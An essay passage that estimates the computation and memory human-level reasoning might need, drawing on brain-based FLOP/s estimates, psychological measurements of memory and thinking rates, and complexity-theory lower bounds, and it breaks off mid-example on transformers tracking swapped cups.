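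Another method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary arithmetic operations a second. This would be a firm upper limit if the brain had to erase bits the way ordinary arithmetic does, but it may not have to. The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano's rough version suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, while a comparison with eight supercomputers gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

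Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. Ten Nvidia V100 chips, which cost about $10,000 each in 2020, could do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at full speed. Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a lower figure somewhat stronger than those to expect a higher one. The reasons for a lower figure include that neurons are noisy and often redundant, and that evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch.

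The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all depend on the same limited understanding of the brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter anything in it, but the methods did not reveal how the chip processes information. This is a reason to have only moderate confidence in neuroscientists' views about which details of a neuron matter.

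### Copying the neurons in detail

Estimates are enormous when the aim is to copy the brain's machinery and not just match its abilities. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the speed needed to run a human brain in software at different levels of detail. The table combines the figures Carlsmith reports with one from AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

| What the program models | FLOP/s |
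|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The electrical behavior of neurons in detail | 10²² |
| The chemistry inside the cells | 10²⁵ |
| The random behavior of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most people expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere between individual spikes and cell chemistry. Carlsmith points out that people who attend such workshops are not a typical sample.

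These figures are high partly because an emulation has to reproduce a particular brain, including what it has learned. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which draws mainly on a 2025 review of the field, compares scanning a brain to learning the parameters of an artificial neural network. A program that reasons about as well as a person doesn't need to copy any particular person's synapses. The estimates do give an idea of how much more computation is needed when a programmer doesn't know what a group of neurons achieves and so has to copy how it works. A copy at the level of cell chemistry would take ten billion times as much computation as Carlsmith's central figure.

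### Whether a gaming computer would be fast enough

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's main method and argues for the low end. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better figure than 10¹⁵, and traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk and some generous rounding. He also prefers the lower firing rate, and settles on 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals arriving at synapses each second. He is comfortable with one operation for each arriving signal. He also finds plausible a theory that the branches of an important type of neuron do little more than combine signals with AND and OR, which would take even less computation.

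He then argues that even this is more computing than reasoning needs, because it is still the amount needed to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate the thousands of interacting transistors and wires in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Both methods work, but the second is slower by orders of magnitude. In December 2025, Byrnes added the example of DICE, a program that simulates every transistor in the circuits of early arcade machines. In 2011, the fastest computer available still could not run *Pong*, a game from 1972, at its proper speed that way.

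By analogy, Byrnes expects a program that uses the brain's methods directly to need perhaps 100 times less computation than one that simulates neurons, a number he gives "without justification". He does not apply this reduction to his headline figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so he calls that figure a very conservative upper bound. By his figures, the RTX 4090 gaming card does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is close to the bound. He is therefore 75 percent confident that a single gaming computer is enough. He is 85 percent confident that a high-end gaming computer of 2033 will be able to run such an AI at at least a fifth of human speed.

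When Byrnes wrote, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for running human-level AI five years after someone first demonstrates it, which is 3,000 times his figure. He suspects that part of the gap comes from the test they were forecasting, which was easier than matching von Neumann and which a very large, inefficient language model might pass.

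Jacob Cannell, whose work on brain-like AI Byrnes quotes, objects that limited memory bandwidth makes a graphics card's advertised speed misleading. By his figures for 2022, a card reaches full speed only if it performs about a thousand operations on each byte it fetches from memory, as it can when multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers. The brain has no such bottleneck, because each synapse both stores information and computes with it.

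A spike uses each synapse it reaches only once, so a graphics card simulating the brain can rarely reuse the data it fetches from memory. A commenter replying to Byrnes on a forum worked out what this would mean for a circuit with 10¹⁴ synapses. Fetching one byte for each of 10¹⁴ spike arrivals a second would require 100 times the memory bandwidth of an RTX 4090, or 100 cards. The synapses could instead be arranged into dense blocks, which the card handles well, but at least nine-tenths of the entries would be zeros because most neurons do not connect to each other. Processing all 10¹⁵ entries 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

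An engineer who designs AI chips made a similar estimate and found that memory capacity was a bigger problem than arithmetic. Forty-eight data-center cards could do the calculations but would hold only about 5 percent of the 68 terabytes needed to store one byte per synapse. The engineer concluded that the job would take about 960 cards and perhaps $50 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

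Byrnes replies that both calculations copy the brain one synapse at a time, which is the mistake in the calculator example. If the brain represents an idea by activating a random handful of neurons from a huge pool, a programmer could give the idea a serial number instead. About 100 neurons often work together as a unit, and a program might do that unit's job without simulating any neurons. He also thinks the brain's knowledge would take up so little memory that the card could read through all of it many times a second. Cannell thinks compressing the knowledge would greatly increase the computation needed to use it. Byrnes was not persuaded but lowered his probabilities a little.

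Cannell's objection seems decisive against running the brain's own circuits on one gaming card. It is weaker against a program designed for the card, which is what Byrnes has in mind. Nobody has written that program, so his 75 percent estimate is mostly a judgment about how good future software will be, and counting spikes can do little to support it.

### How much of the brain reasoning uses

These figures all cover a whole brain, which also sees, hears, smells and controls a body. If Turing was right that most of the brain handles visual impressions, a machine that only had to reason might need much less.

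The anatomy supports this only slightly. Byrnes puts the visual cortex at 18 percent of the cortex. Carlsmith estimates that it has 1 to 10 percent of the neurons in the whole brain, though its share might be larger by volume or energy use. Byrnes also estimates, partly from brain scans and the effects of injuries, that at least about 10 percent of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information a language model contains, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts about the world. By Byrnes's figures, vision takes up less than twice as much of the cortex as language and general knowledge.

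Movement makes a bigger difference to the neuron count. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but a smaller share of its synapses. Byrnes regards it as a massive workaround for slow signals between neurons, a problem a computer would not have. Leaving it out would cut an estimate based on neurons about fivefold, and one based on synapses by less.

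Planning is harder to locate. According to Carlsmith, neuroscientists have become less inclined to think that each region of the cortex specializes in one task. Even the visual cortex takes part in movement, prediction and learning. Someone working out how to get a sofa through a doorway, for example, is planning, but probably uses the visual cortex to do it. Any single percentage for reasoning therefore depends partly on what we choose to count.

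Comparisons between species also suggest that vision does not need most of a human brain. In 1976, Moravec wrote that forming images takes about a billion neurons, while every animal close to human intelligence has about 100 billion. If so, seeing takes about a hundredth of the neurons that near-human intelligence does. But brain size is only a rough guide to how much computation intelligence needs. Moravec also ranked some birds with the cleverest mammals, even though flight keeps their brains small, and elephants' brains are three to four times the size of ours.

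If reasoning uses a tenth of the brain, Carlsmith's central estimate falls from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Moravec's from 10¹⁴ to 10¹³. The PDP-10, at about 10⁶ instructions a second, would still be ten million times too slow by Moravec's reduced figure. The 286 that Yudkowsky thought might be enough could do about 1.8 million additions a second, so it would be more than five million times too slow. If reasoning used only a hundredth of the brain, each gap would be ten times smaller.

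Anyone who thinks such a machine could reason must also assume that neurons are so badly suited to logic that a computer could reach the same conclusions with a millionth of the operations or less. Moravec made a claim of this kind in his evolutionary explanation of his paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, he wrote that the parts of the brain responsible for rational thinking "are not well organized".

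The best evidence for this is mental arithmetic, which Moravec estimates people do at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second. If all reasoning were like long multiplication, the PDP-10 would have been much faster than necessary.

Moravec's own explanation of why people calculate so badly makes it risky to generalize from this. *Ripples and Puddles* describes a clerk's work as hard mainly because the clerk has to suppress almost everything else the brain is doing, from noticing the smell of the ink to worrying about the family. Other reasoning uses those deeper processes. People use a sense of proportion to guess the next digit in a long division, and an ability to see shapes and symmetries to work through proofs in geometry. A machine that reasons in this way would have to do some of the same work, which the brain may do efficiently.

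Byrnes makes a comparison closer to everyday thinking. He estimates that a forward and a backward pass through GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, together take about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, and he treats the pair as roughly one thought. (The forward pass predicts the next token. The backward pass, which is needed only in training, calculates how to adjust the parameters.) If a tenth of the cortex does similar work at 10¹³ FLOP/s, and a thought lasts about 0.3 seconds, the brain uses 3 × 10¹² operations per thought, ten times as many as GPT-3. This may overstate GPT-3's efficiency, because a forward pass produces only one token. If each token took the same number of operations, a thought that took ten tokens to express would require as many operations as the brain uses. A better program might need far less computation, but to reason on a PDP-10 it would have to be ten million times as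 efficient as the brain, and GPT-3 was at most ten times as efficient at language.

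## Measurements of how much people remember and how fast they think

Estimates scaled up from neurons describe the brain's machinery, much of which may be redundant. Psychologists have also measured how much people remember and how quickly they turn what they see or think into a choice. Both the amount and the rate are surprisingly low, and some writers have taken them as a sign that modest hardware could match a person.

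### Two bits a second

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, published *How Much Do People Remember?*, which measured memory the way engineers measure a telephone line, by comparing what goes in with what comes out. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments he used, some his own and some other people's. Volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. The experimenters tested them minutes or days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would help them answer.

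People can get some of these answers right by luck or common sense, so the experimenters often gave the same questions to a group who had never seen the material, and Landauer used the difference between the groups. Information theory provides a way to convert such scores into bits. If guessing is right half the time, an answer that is always right carries one bit, and an answer that is right 90 percent of the time carries about half a bit. Dividing the total number of bits by the study time gives a rate.

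The rate was very close to 2 bits a second for every kind of material. The tests came after a delay, so this rate excludes whatever people forgot in the first minutes or days. Someone who learned at this rate for sixteen hours a day would have taken in 2.9 billion bits by age 70, before subtracting what they forgot over the years. Landauer estimated a lifetime total of somewhat over 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes), about what Turing had guessed a machine would need for the imitation game.

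Merkle, a computer scientist, thought the figure was probably right to within a factor of ten. He concluded that people could build a machine with human abilities using "little more hardware than we now have", if they knew how to organize it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar calculation in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). He calculated that a person who learned 2 bits a second for twelve hours a day would learn about 3 billion bits in 100 years, which would fit on a compact disc.

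Merkle's conclusion goes well beyond Landauer's measurement, which covered only storage. A machine with enough storage may still be far too slow. The experiments also tested only material that people had studied and that an experimenter could ask about. Merkle acknowledged that they left out skills such as riding a bicycle. Minsky knew of no good estimates of how much memory painting or skiing takes, though he saw no reason why they should take more. Landauer titled a follow-up paper, apparently as a warning, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

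### Far more synapses than memories

Counting synapses gives much larger figures. The brain has an estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each might hold a few bits. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) assume 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each and get about 50 terabytes, roughly half a million times Landauer's total. The review *Evolution of the human brain* gives a storage capacity of 1.25 terabytes.

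These figures describe how much the brain could hold if every synapse stored something different. They also assume that synapses store memories, which some biologists doubt. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) points out that fruit fly larvae trained to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. If cells store memories in molecules instead, counting synapses doesn't measure how much the brain can remember.

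Tests of picture memory seem to support a large capacity. Timothy Brady and colleagues (2008) showed people 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each over five and a half hours. They then showed pairs of pictures and asked which one had appeared before. People were right 92 percent of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object, and 87 percent of the time when it showed the same object in a different state or position.

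By a rough calculation, the easier test requires few bits. Suppose the brain gives each picture a random code and keeps a list of the codes it has seen. A person then gets confused only when a new picture's code matches one on the list, and even then guesses right half the time.

- Errors: 8 percent wrong answers mean a false match in 16 percent of pairs.
- Codes: 2,500 ÷ 0.16 = about 15,600 possible codes.
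- Size: 15,600 is close to 2¹⁴, so each code needs about 14 bits.

The session allowed about 8 seconds per picture, so this comes to 1.8 bits a second, close to Landauer's estimate. Counting only the three seconds of viewing, the rate is 4.7 bits a second. The harder test suggests that people stored more. Two extra bits would be enough to tell an open cabinet from a closed one if people knew in advance that the door mattered. Since they didn't, they probably remembered many other, untested details too. A recognition test therefore measures the least that people must have stored, and Landauer's total could be well below what a brain holds.

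### How savants changed one estimate

Minsky wrote that nobody seemed to have learned even a hundred books word for word, though Byrnes considered a reported exception. In the original version of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes supposed that the tenth of the cortex that holds language and general knowledge stores about 10¹⁰ bits. He based this on a rough comparison with language models, which depends on how many bits a model stores per parameter. Multiplying by ten for the whole cortex gives 10¹¹ bits, or about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he calculated that a person would have to store 100 bits a second for 25 years to fill that much memory, a rate that seemed to him too high if anything.

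A reader then reminded Byrnes of Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian famous for his memory, and Kim Peek, an American who had supposedly memorized 9,000 or even 12,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that 9,000 books would take up about 3 gigabytes if Peek stored them as efficiently compressed English. They would take up much more if Peek also remembered how each page looked, and he had memorized telephone directories too, which are hard to compress. Byrnes decided his 10-gigabyte limit was "pretty shaky" and raised it to 100 gigabytes.

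Peek's feat would be hard to reconcile with the laboratory results. Learning 3 gigabytes in fifty years of sixteen-hour days would mean retaining an average of 23 bits a second, more than ten times Landauer's rate. Zheng and Meister doubt that anyone has a photographic memory, since such people would win every memory contest. The best scientific report they know of, from 1970, describes one person who could apparently remember a pattern of 10,000 random dots well enough to combine it with another pattern seen on a different day. They know of no later study that confirms it. An anecdote about one reader justifies widening the margin of error, as Byrnes did, but 100 gigabytes is still a cautious upper limit rather than a measurement.

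Byrnes also corrected a mistake that matters more for hardware: he had confused the amount of useful information in a memory with the memory's capacity. A language model with 100 billion parameters that has trained on a single token has enormous capacity but has learned almost nothing. He suggests that a learner needs this spare capacity to keep track of a vast number of unlikely ideas about the world, in case evidence for one of them slowly builds up. After it has finished learning, it can discard most of these ideas. This might explain why engineers often get a better small model by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

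Other synapses may be duplicates. Each small patch of the visual cortex apparently has to learn to detect edges for itself, while an artificial network can learn once and apply the same parameters across the whole image. A synapse both stores information and calculates with it, so a fact that the brain uses in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses.

On this account, a machine that starts with a person's knowledge could be much smaller than one that has to acquire it. But it might not keep reasoning as well as a person for long. Byrnes thinks people's main advantage over the AI of 2023 was the ability to figure out how to do things they did not already know how to do, and a machine without spare capacity might lose some of that ability.

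Not all of a large memory needs to be fast. Someone may see nothing familiar in a painting until a friend mentions a drawing from school, and then the likeness is obvious. Byrnes infers that the brain does not search all of its memory for each thought. A machine that worked the same way could keep most of its knowledge on a slow disk, provided it could find the right part when needed.

### Ten bits a second

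Landauer measured how quickly people store information, and Zheng and Meister collected measurements of how quickly people use it. Zheng and Meister count how many different things a person could have done in a given time, including only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a key slightly harder when typing does not change the text, so it does not add to the count.

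A fast typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

Finger speed does not seem to be what limits people. In blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, players study the cube before covering their eyes and solving it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to memorize one, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits a second, while one who memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9. Top players of the video game StarCraft reach 10 to 17 bits a second.

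The results vary more than the headline figure suggests. Reading runs at 28 to 45 bits a second and speech at 39, although Zheng and Meister think the figure for speech should be lower because language is repetitive. Some figures are rough. Zheng and Meister put expert Tetris at about 7 bits a second, but the numbers they give, up to 36 ways to place a piece and three or four pieces a second, work out to between 16 and 21. Their main point still holds, since every result is tiny compared with what the senses take in.

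They estimate that each of the 6 million color-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion bits a second in all. That is more than 100 million times the 10 bits a second of human behavior. The ratio is smaller at the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain and which they estimate carries at most about 100 million bits a second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a figure of 10 million bits a second, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas, which is still a million times the rate of behavior.

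Zheng and Meister use the slow rate to estimate an upper limit on how much a person can know. Someone who took in 10 bits a second day and night for 100 years would gather less than 4 gigabytes. They add 0.8 gigabytes for the human genome, on the generous assumption that all of it independently shapes the brain, for a total of about 5 gigabytes.

| Estimate | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
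| Landauer (1986) | Material people can later recognize, over a lifetime | 125 MB |
| Zheng and Meister | Everything learned at 10 bits a second in 100 years, plus the genome | 5 GB |
| Byrnes, original | Knowledge, by comparison with language models | at most 10 GB |
| Byrnes, corrected | The same, allowing for savants | at most 100 GB |
| Zheng and Meister | Every synapse, at 5 bits each | 50 TB |

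A computer that stored everything a person learns in a lifetime would still need a program equivalent to whatever people are born with. Based on the upper limit set by the genome, that program could be several times larger than Landauer's estimate of everything a person remembers.

### What the critics say the figure leaves out

In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, a reply published in 2025, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, according to Xie and Alanwar. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski think movement occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person handles.

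The objection seems right. Someone crossing a rocky beach has to adjust every step, and a small difference in where a foot lands can cause a fall. Most of these adjustments aren't deliberate, so a count of deliberate choices misses them. In one of the studies Zheng and Meister rely on, people moved their forearms between targets at 10 to 12 bits a second, but that figure measures how quickly and accurately they hit the targets and leaves out the work of coordinating each muscle.

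Zheng and Meister had already answered a related objection, that people absorb a great deal unconsciously. They give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, which partly reorganized the kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning this perfectly would take only about 2 bits. The example concerns learning, so it does not answer Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection about movement. It is also weak evidence about how much a child learns from a richer environment. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has already taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. If the brain kept even a ten-thousandth of that, it would store 100 gigabytes.

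The critics' argument sharpens the contrast between thinking and perception, because they still describe deliberate thought as slow and attribute the large flows of information to sensing and moving.

### How much work can lie behind each bit

A machine that outputs only 10 bits a second may still need more than a small computer, as chess shows. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, and a player in a serious game might spend three minutes choosing one. Suppose a simple program examines every sequence of four moves and uses 100 instructions to evaluate each position it reaches.

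- Output: choosing one move out of 35 takes about 5 bits.
- Rate: 5 bits ÷ 180 seconds = 0.03 bits a second.
- Search: 35⁴ = about 1.5 million positions.
- Work: 1.5 million × 100 = 150 million instructions, or 30 million for each bit.

The PDP-10 in McCarthy's laboratory could have done this in two and a half minutes. Deep Blue, by Moravec's estimate, did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, so in three minutes it would have used about 10¹⁴ instructions per bit. A program that looks up the position in a stored list of openings needs very few instructions. All three might play the same move, so someone who saw only the move could not tell which program chose it.

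Similarly, ResNet-152, an image network that Carlsmith cites, performs about 10¹⁰ operations to put a picture into one of 1,000 categories. The answer carries about 10 bits of information, so each bit takes about a billion operations.

Zheng and Meister consider it a mystery that the brain uses billions of neurons to produce so little, and they don't claim that slow thinking must need little computing power. But they describe evidence that simple decisions need few neurons. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of how monkeys make choices in experiments, though those choices were far simpler than planning a journey or finding a proof. A fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The front part of the human cortex, which is important in planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies, and Zheng and Meister suggest that the extra neurons may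 be needed to switch quickly among thousands of small tasks.

They are also puzzled that people follow only one line of thought at a time. Even a chess grandmaster considers possible moves one after another. But a single thought may draw on a large part of the brain at once, so a computer might need more than one modest processor to copy it. If the whole brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate, it performs 10¹⁴ for every bit of behavior, though nobody knows what fraction of them the thought requires.

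At the measured rates, a machine that must use everything the eye sends to the brain has to process at least 10 million bits a second. One that converses by typing has to handle only a few dozen bits a second, a rate at which even a Commodore 64 could read text.

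## What mathematics proves about the least time and memory reasoning can take

A Commodore 64 could read a typed question, but it is harder to say how much computation is needed to answer it. Studies of brains and volunteers cannot establish a minimum, because that requires a proof. Mathematicians have proved a few such lower bounds, some since 2025.

### Unrelated facts take up room

The simplest proof works by counting. Suppose a machine must give the right telephone number for any of 10,000 subscribers, each with a random seven-digit number.

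- One subscriber: 10⁷ possible numbers = about 23.3 bits.
- All subscribers: 10,000 × 23.3 = about 233,000 bits, or 29 kilobytes.

A machine with less memory than this has fewer possible states than there are possible directories. Whatever program it runs, at least two different directories would leave it in the same state, so it would give the same answers for both, and some of those answers would be wrong. A machine that is allowed some mistakes needs less memory. To get 90 percent of a million unrelated yes-or-no questions right, it needs about 530,000 bits instead of a million. The bits can be on a slow disk or across a network, provided the machine can reach them.

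Most human knowledge is less random than a telephone directory. For example, someone who can multiply doesn't need to store the 37 times table. The least memory a body of knowledge can take is the length of the shortest program that could regenerate it, a measure that Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin developed independently. But McCarthy points out that no general method can prove that a program is the shortest, or even close to it. Compressing an encyclopedia therefore gives an estimate of how much memory is sufficient, but no general method can determine how much smaller it could get. This is also why the forum post's argument about English and the Commodore 64 is so hard to turn into a proof.

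### Reading the input

The size of the input sets a minimum number of reads for some kinds of perception. A program that must decide whether a picture contains a white pixel can't safely answer "no" until it has read every pixel, because any it skipped might have been white. For a one-megapixel camera taking ten pictures a second, that means 10 million reads a second, which is ten times the number of instructions the PDP-10 could carry out in that time. Reading a 300-character logic puzzle takes only 300 reads.

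If we compare only the lower bounds that are this easy to prove, thinking takes far less work than seeing. This is probably the best theoretical form of the claim, but it has a serious weakness, because mathematicians can rarely prove that a problem takes much more work than reading its input.

Such proofs are hard to find for circuits made of simple logic gates. In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved a lower bound for deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the bound grows as the length of the list times a power of its logarithm. All earlier bounds of this kind had grown only in proportion to the length of the input. The model's proof dealt with a different kind of network, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a computer-checked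 proof connecting it to logic circuits.

For some perceptual work, the minimum number of operations is close to the size of the input. The Fourier transform, which splits a sound into its frequencies, takes about N × √(log N) operations on N samples if the program may use only simple linear operations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved this number is both sufficient and necessary. For one second of CD-quality sound, that is about four operations per sample, ignoring constants. Nobody has a comparable result for logic puzzles in general, and many people suspect that some of them are much harder.

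### Short problems with long searches

Suppose a host must divide 100 wedding guests between two rooms. Each rule names three guests, for example "Ana is in the garden room, or Ben is not, or Carla is", and at least one of the three parts must be true. A few hundred rules fit on a few pages, and the host can check any plan against them in minutes. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years to try them all. A good program can skip most of them, since one bad choice often rules out many plans, but no known program is fast on every possible list of rules.

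This is an example of 3-SAT, a form of the satisfiability problem. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose answers can be checked quickly. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Most theorists believe that no fast method for 3-SAT exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch gives two reasons to believe it. Many people have looked for a fast method and failed, and finding one would also give fast methods for all those other problems. Gasarch finds the second reason more compelling but accepts that neither is a proof.

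Mathematicians have proved so little about the minimum time satisfiability takes that, as of June 2026, they could not rule out a quadratic-time algorithm, though almost nobody believes one exists. Such an algorithm would take about a million steps on a formula of 1,000 symbols, or one second on the PDP-10. That month the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow suggested that anyone hoping to prove P ≠ NP should start by proving that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm, and added that they would fail at that too, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026).

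From 1999, many theorists relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed for 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to some fixed multiple of the number of variables. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved it false. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than the number of variables. The evidence for the hypothesis had been that nobody had found a faster algorithm, and the forum post's confident claim about the Cray-1 similarly rested on nobody having found the program.

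The new algorithms are not useful for planning wedding seating. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version is faster than trying every combination only when there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Fortnow adds that OpenAI's result gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

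AI models have also proved that some problems are hard. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a quantity that can count the ways to assign n workers to n jobs when each worker can do only some of them. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound on the number of operations needed by a circuit that can only add and multiply. The bound is e raised to the power of (log n)^(4/3), with an unspecified constant multiplying the exponent. If that constant were 1, the bound for 1,000 workers would be about 500,000 operations, which is less than the million needed to read the table of who can do which job. The best known method needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations.

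The theorem is a major result about how difficulty grows, but it gives no useful minimum for a problem of this size. A proof of P ≠ NP might have the same limitation. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the October results, then raised it to 96 after VP ≠ VNP. A day later, he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far".

### People do not solve the worst cases either

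McCarthy thought that complexity theory was relevant to AI but that it did not address AI's fundamental problems. People often solve NP-complete problems much faster than the general algorithms guarantee, but they can't do so every time. A machine as capable as a person therefore doesn't need a method that always works. McCarthy believed that people and programs succeed by relying on properties of problems and methods that neither complexity theorists nor AI researchers had identified precisely.

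A Sudoku puzzle with 50 empty squares, for example, can be filled in 9⁵⁰ ways, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, yet people often solve such puzzles within an hour. They can't be trying every combination, even unconsciously. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, enough to try every combination of only about 62 yes-or-no choices. Solvers must be using features of the puzzle to avoid nearly all of the search.

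In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow writes that good software tools now solve or closely approximate many practical cases of satisfiability and the traveling salesman problem. He regards a proof that a problem is NP-complete as a starting point for trying other approaches, whereas a famous cartoon in a 1979 textbook implied that it was a reason to give up.

McCarthy's reply seems right as an answer to the claim that worst-case hardness makes human-level reasoning require a lot of computation, but it doesn't support the idea that reasoning requires little. Some problems that people care about have short statements and short answers but still take enormous effort to solve. Whether Landau–Siegel zeros exist is a famous problem about prime numbers. OpenAI's proof that they do not was originally eight pages long. The mathematician Ben Green then cut it to five,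 凤凰网 reports. An expert could check those five pages in a few hours, but mathematicians had spent decades failing to find them. A better judge of which step to try next, like Turing's "brilliant" reasoner, might have found them quickly. No theorem establishes how much computation that judgment takes.

### Less memory, far more time

A program that takes t steps can't fill more than about t cells of memory, because writing to each cell takes a step. In the 1970s Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant proved that about t ÷ log t cells are always enough, if the program can be rewritten and given more time. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, reduced this to about √(t × log t). For a program that takes a trillion steps, ignoring constants:

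- The 1970s result: 10¹² ÷ 40 = 25 billion cells.
- Williams's result: √(10¹² × 40) = 6.3 million cells.

If each cell holds one bit, 6.3 million cells come to 0.8 megabytes, about a tenth of the Cray-1's memory.

Williams divides the program's run into blocks. Computing each block requires the results of only a few earlier blocks. Instead of storing those results, the new program recalculates them whenever it needs them, which means recalculating the blocks before them, and so on back to the start. The obvious way to do this saves no memory, because the program must keep partial results at every stage. But BLOG@CACM's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* points out that memory, unlike time, can be reused. In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz found a way to reuse the same memory at each stage, and Williams applied it to whole programs.

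The method is far too slow to be practical. With blocks of 6.3 million steps, the original run has about 160,000 blocks. If each block depends on two others, recalculating everything could take up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ block calculations, a number with about 48,000 digits. The theorem shows only that a small memory does not by itself rule out a long calculation.

The theorem also doesn't reduce the memory needed to store facts. It limits only working memory, which doesn't include the input the program reads, so a language model would still need memory for its parameters. Williams does not know how to extend the result to ordinary computers, which can jump to any memory address, except when the order in which a program visits addresses is easy to work out in advance.

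The theorem implies a minimum time for deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, will finish without exceeding a given memory limit. Williams proves that on a multitape Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, this time must grow nearly as fast as the square of the problem's length. The task resembles reasoning more than counting pixels does. But for a problem 1,000 symbols long, squaring the length gives only a million steps, ignoring constants.

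### Tracking cups with a transformer

Researchers have proved sharper limits for particular designs. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens at once, so a longer text requires more computation but passes through the same number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have developed much of the theory of what this fixed depth prevents transformers from computing, including in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

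Suppose five cups stand in a row and somebody keeps swapping two of them.

- Start: A B C D E
- Swap the first and second: B A C D E
- Swap the second and third: B C A D E
- Swap the first and fifth: E C A D B

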